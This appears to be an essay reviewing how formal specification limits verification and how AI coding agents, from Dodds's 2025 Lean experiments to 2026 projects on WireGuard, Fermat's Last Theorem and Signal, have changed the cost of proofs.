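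A web browser's real specification may be a collection of stories about what users want to do, which are very hard to express formally. Most systems have plenty of informal specifications, but each covers only part of the system and they are inconsistent with each other. Clients have given Dodds anything from a two-slide presentation to 7,000 pages of requirements. When he reports that the software doesn't match the document, they may tell him that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed the design six months ago.

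His main example is PDF, which should be an easy case because it has a maintained standard and many working programs. Galois spent several years formalising it in DaeDaLus for SafeDocs, a DARPA programme on document security that began in 2018. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* explains one problem the work uncovered. A small image embedded in a PDF page has properties such as its width, which the file may label either `Width` or `W`. For at least 27 years, the standard didn't specify what a viewer should do if a file used both labels with different values. Galois made a test file with eight such images, and six prominent viewers displayed it in different ways.

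The engineers found the gap while trying to simplify their DaeDaLus description. Two labels led to the same type of value, so the engineers asked the PDF Association, the industry body, whether they could treat them as one. Its working group decided that the abbreviation takes precedence when a file contains both labels, though it could have banned such files, in line with an existing rule against duplicates. Galois describes such decisions as a compromise between a simple rule and what existing viewers do.

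DARPA (2023) reports that the SafeDocs teams filed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard, 88 of which had been fully resolved and approved. Dodds is proud of the work but thinks the overall specification failed both to match how real PDF readers behave and to define how they should. PDF readers try to repair faulty files because users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each reader makes different repairs. Galois could classify some files in a large collection as clearly good or clearly malicious, but for most it could not tell. Both accounts can be true, because writing a formal specification can resolve individual ambiguities in a standard without producing a complete definition that everyone accepts.

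### When proofs become cheap

Dodds predicted that if AI made proofs easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want", he wrote. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) is a good test of this prediction because it combines easily produced proofs with cryptographic software, which Dodds considers easy to specify.

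Coding agents running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The proof tool GNATprove generated 49,280 conditions from the collection and proved all of them. A human supervisor gave general direction but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. One component, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM that is designed to withstand quantum computers, took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates from this single comparison that the agents reduced human working time by a factor of 20 to 40.

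Two of the bugs that escaped proof are instructive:

- FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. The official test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.
- In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent put two inputs in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys. The initial handshake still appeared to work, because it didn't depend on those keys. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

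GNATprove's results were correct in both cases. It had proved that these components were free of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds access, but not that they computed the right values. Philipp presents the FrodoKEM bug as "A Correct Proof of a Wrong Specification". "Missing" seems more accurate than "wrong", since the proof didn't cover what the encoder should compute.

This supports Dodds's prediction, but the problem appeared sooner than he expected. Specification was already the weak point in cryptography, where published standards define the right answer. *VeriBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must state and prove theorems about code, also found that stating the theorem was at least as serious a bottleneck as proving it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* argues that AI-written specifications mostly contain weak properties, which rule out few real mistakes.

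Dodds also suggested test cases as a way forward, since each one specifies what should happen on a single input and developers write them willingly because they are immediately useful. Philipp's results support this, since tests caught both bugs. But the encoder passed the official tests for the smallest size, so partial specifications such as tests still need to cover the cases that differ. The tests also worked because they came from outside the project. An agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in its code and its tests, and the code will then pass.

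Tests can help check a specification as well as code. In an example from Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026), a small program sorts the array 3, 2, 1, and an engineer proves from the sorting function's specification alone that the result must be 1, 2, 3. The proof would fail if the specification required only ascending order, because three zeros would also meet that requirement. A designer who cannot read the formulas can still confirm that 1, 2, 3 is the right answer, so an assistant like the one Galois proposed could use such examples in its questions.

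As a more thorough remedy, Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications alongside their prose. With such a specification for SSH, the swapped inputs could have caused a proof to fail. A specification for PDF would be harder to produce because the standards body would first have to decide how programs should handle the many files that don't follow the existing standard.

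## Proving theorems with coding agents

In a May 2024 talk, Dodds recommended language models only for small problems and predicted that they would stay "unacceptably unreliable for the near future". He also reported that they had been very bad at logical reasoning and mathematics in the protocol experiments. This weakness seemed to rule them out for interactive theorem provers, where the user has to supply the reasoning.

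Dodds changed his mind within a year and a half. His Bluesky feed (Dodds 2025) first shows the shift in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark with a private test set. He expected such models to become cheap soon and to make automated mathematics much more powerful. In September 2025 he reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was good at theorem proving, and compared the experience to building racing engines all your life and being lapped by a supermarket trolley.

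### Five tasks in proof engineering

Dodds taught himself Lean in 2025 and found it frustrating. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes his search for shortcuts. Lean's built-in solvers helped with a limited range of problems. He then installed models from a couple of recent papers that specialised in proving individual Lean theorems, and none of them really helped. He tried them too casually for this to count against the models, but he had an explanation for why they were the wrong tool. Proving a theorem is only the fourth of the five tasks he does when he formalizes a theory, meaning that he rewrites it so that a prover can check it:

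1. Decide which concepts and theorems the theory needs.
2. Express them in Lean's syntax, types and libraries.
3. Break large theorems into smaller ones, called lemmas.
4. Prove each theorem.
5. Find out why Lean rejected something.

A problem in one task often forces changes in another. Dodds tried to prove that an operation was associative, meaning that (a · b) · c always equals a · (b · c), but the theorem was false because of the data type he had chosen earlier. He had to replace that type with a finite map, a table with a limited number of entries, and then rewrite several definitions and proofs. A model that only proves theorems could not have helped much, because the fault was in a definition elsewhere.

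This work resembles software engineering, so Dodds tried Claude Code, a tool built for software engineering. If a user asks why the theorem `compose_is_assoc` seems unprovable, Claude Code might search the project for it, run Lean for error messages, read the relevant definitions and look up the library documentation. It can then propose a fix, ask permission to edit the file and run Lean again. For a single proof, it follows the guess-and-check loop but decides for itself what to read and try next.

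Dodds thinks Lean's strictness is partly why this works. Lean rejects almost every mistake, which is tiring for people but gives an agent detailed feedback. He suggests that tools for agents should be even stricter and produce more information about each failure, whereas tools for people try to condense it.

### Formalizing an old paper

As a test, Dodds chose *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, a paper he had written with three colleagues in 2009 and largely forgotten. It concerns concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and can interfere with each other. Each thread holds permissions that control what it may do. For example, one thread might be allowed to increase a shared counter but not reset it. The paper defines a small programming language, the permissions and a logic for proving that threads obey them, and then proves theorems about how these relate to each other.

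Dodds started with an empty project. Claude Code converted the paper and its technical report to plain text and wrote a plan for what to formalize and in what order. Dodds then acted as "project manager", typically telling the agent to start on the next stage. He wrote almost no Lean himself, apart from fixing a few errors, mostly in syntax.

He also had the agent write each theorem's statement before attempting the proof. Lean allows this through a placeholder called `sorry`, as in

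`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry`

Lean accepts this line with a warning, and later proofs can use `swap` as if it were proved. The agent can therefore check that the statements fit together before it proves them. It must eventually replace every `sorry` with a proof, because anything that depends on one is still unproved. After each significant step that built without errors, the agent saved a version of the project.

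When Dodds wrote about the experiment, he was about halfway through the plan. The project had 2,535 lines of Lean, of which about 1,232 were proof. The agent had worked on all five tasks and had also made the switch to finite maps, although its first attempt failed and Dodds supervised the second closely.

### How the agent failed

Dodds sorted his experience with the agent into five kinds of outcome:

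| Outcome | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle | Rare | The agent finished a large, complex task at the first attempt |
| Slow progress | The typical case | The first attempt went in the right direction but needed more rounds with Dodds |
| Thrashing | Fairly common | The agent kept trying similar fixes for the same error |
| Shallow persistent mistake | Fairly rare | The agent repeatedly failed to fix something simple, often a syntax error |
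| Deep persistent mistake | Rare | The agent misunderstood a concept, and Lean reported no error |

Thrashing often followed a change that affected much of the project, such as redefining a core type. Better feedback could reduce some of these failures. About halfway through, Dodds installed an add-on that let the agent inspect the state of an unfinished proof, search the code and run small tests, and the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems. Many other errors looked random to him, so he suggested running several agents in parallel and keeping the best result.

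Neither remedy would help much with the deep mistakes. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into code comments, then later read those comments and treated them as correct. By the time Dodds noticed, several other changes could depend on the error. He needed his experience with theorem proving to find and undo these mistakes. His hope that such agents will let non-experts use theorem provers therefore depends on later models making far fewer deep mistakes.

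### Whether the agent saved time

Dodds thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand, mainly because of the deep mistakes. He also lost time waiting, because each request took about 5 to 10 minutes, which was too short for him to switch to other work.

This was a guess, since nobody formalized the same paper by hand for comparison. Dodds himself cites a study by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, in which programmers believed an AI agent had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Unlike theirs, Dodds's impression was unfavorable to the agent.

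Dodds's next experiment, in October 2025, went faster. He used Claude Code with ACL2, a theorem prover that was new to him. In about four hours he had more than 50 proofs, translated from the textbook series *Software Foundations*, and a server that let the agent keep an ACL2 session open. Public examples of ACL2 are scarce, so by his 2024 rule of thumb a model should have been weak at it. But textbook theorems are an easier target than a research paper, because someone has already chosen the definitions and knows that the theorems are true. The agent therefore had little chance to make the kind of conceptual mistake that had slowed Dodds down so much in Lean.

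By 2026, experts were reporting large time savings on research-scale proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker rejects programs that could use references to data unsafely. The work took 27 working days, about a quarter of the estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a similar result in Rocq, the proof assistant used by *Software Foundations*. An expert working on a compiler used Claude Code to complete a 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours, when a comparable one had taken months by hand.

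One of these comparisons also relies on an estimate and the other on a different proof, but the savings are large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse them. Dodds's finding that the agent was slower than working by hand now seems specific to the models of mid-2025.

### Proved theorems and unaudited definitions

Besides his reservations about speed, Dodds had much less confidence in the formalization than if an expert had written it, because nobody had carefully audited the definitions. He did trust the theorems that Lean had checked.

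Suppose the paper has a theorem that every program verified in its logic is safe. If the agent defined "safe" so loosely that every program qualified, Lean would accept a proof of the theorem, just as a verifier would accept an array of zeros under the incomplete sorting specification. The agent might also make a subtler error, such as leaving out one way threads can interfere, and the theorem would then hold only for a simpler language than the paper's.

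Dodds was somewhat reassured that the definitions were consistent enough to prove things about and looked plausible. Neither is strong evidence that they were correct, because an overly simple definition usually makes proofs easier and language models are good at producing plausible text. He wrote that in the best case, a few core definitions would be obviously correct and a reader would need to check only those, but he suspected that most formalizations don't allow this.

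He said definitions made up more than 60% of the code, but his own line counts give a lower share. Of the 2,535 lines, 1,232 were proof. That leaves 1,303, or about 51%, and some of those must be theorem statements. He may have counted differently or at another stage of the project. On either figure, Lean could check about half the code or more only for consistency with its own rules.

This problem has since become common in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns readers to run further tests on AI-written Lean before trusting it. Its example is a set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the post's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never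 claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### HighVoltage and the WireGuard handshake

Galois' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists the Claude Code experiment among the year's highlights. In 2026, Galois began a much more ambitious test on software that people already depend on. Galois' *High Voltage* describes this project, HighVoltage, as a joint effort with Math, Inc., which builds Gauss, an AI agent for formal proofs. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, an American research institute, conceived and funded the project.

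The target is WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between computers over the public internet. Before two computers can exchange data, they perform a handshake to confirm each other's identity and agree on encryption keys. The project will try to verify the Linux kernel's code for this handshake, which is about 1,200 lines of C. That is eight times the length of the Salsa20 code that GPT-4 helped prove memory-safe in 2023, and the project aims to prove more than memory safety.

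The two organisations are attempting the same task with different tools:

- Galois is using the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a mature set of definitions and proof rules for C programs in Rocq.
- Math, Inc. is using Lean, where tools for verifying C are newer, and will help improve them as it goes.

A complete proof would establish that the code is memory safe and does what the protocol specification requires, for every input the specification covers. It would not by itself show that WireGuard keeps messages secret. Secrecy depends on the design of the protocol, for which other researchers have already published a computer-checked proof. To combine the two results, someone would have to show that both describe the same protocol. The proof would also rely on the usual assumptions about the compiler and the rest of the kernel.

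Galois calls the project "win-win" because a failure would also be useful. If the teams can't finish, they plan to document exactly where the tools, methods or AI fell short, so other researchers know what to work on.

How useful that would be depends on whether the teams can tell why a proof failed. As with CNnotator, the cause could be the tool, the agent or a bug in the C code, and here the specification might also be wrong. Galois doesn't list finding a bug among the possible outcomes, but one would matter most to WireGuard's users. Having two teams helps, because if one completes the proof, the other's failure probably comes from its tools or its agent. If both get stuck at the same place, the code or the specification becomes a more likely cause.

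Neither team had published an outcome by early December 2026. Galois still lists the AI verification of "legacy VPN software" among its current projects.

### The forecast of cheap proofs

Dodds ended his 2025 article by predicting that theorem proving would become "cheap, abundant, and automatic". He expected general-purpose AI to make much of his field's clever, specialised work obsolete, as it had in image recognition and translation. But he thought ideas from formal methods would remain essential, because AI agents, like people, need tools for breaking down, analysing and debugging proofs. In the abstract for a talk that autumn, *What works and doesn’t selling formal methods in industry* (Dodds, 2025), he said that AI "will probably change everything". By the following April, in *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (Dodds, 2026), he was considering whether engineers could verify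 AI-written code as fast as the AI produced it.

The forecast has held up well. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), and the only human mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions.

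This result fits both halves of Dodds's prediction. The model was general-purpose, but its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and stores statements separately from proofs. These features are much larger versions of the written plan and `sorry` placeholders that Dodds had used with one agent.

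The Fermat proof also largely avoids the problem of unaudited definitions. Its final statement uses only basic concepts such as whole numbers and powers, and a program confirmed that it matches the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Claude wrote many definitions for the proof, but none appears in that statement, so a bad one could have blocked the proof but not changed what the theorem means. Dodds's theorems do have this problem, because they are about a programming language and a system of permissions whose only definitions in Lean are the agent's.

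In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system of agents called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, but the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. Among other things, the agents proved forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals current keys still can't read old messages.

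These proofs apply to the machine code for one family of processors, so unlike with a proof about WireGuard's C code, users don't have to trust the compiler. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library.

Prover agents worked without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against an approved specification. A separate agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Users have to trust these specifications and the formal description of the processor's instructions, which together are about 26,000 lines long. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof, whereas users had to trust about half of Dodds's project. But it is ten times the length of his entire project, and he had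 already thought those definitions would be arduous to audit.

The researchers tested whether their specifications were strong enough to catch real flaws by running AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, long since fixed. According to a *Wired* report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the system correctly identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. A specification too weak to exclude these bugs would have let the old code pass. The test can't rule out gaps that no known bug has exposed, but it is a much better check on a specification than whether it looks plausible.
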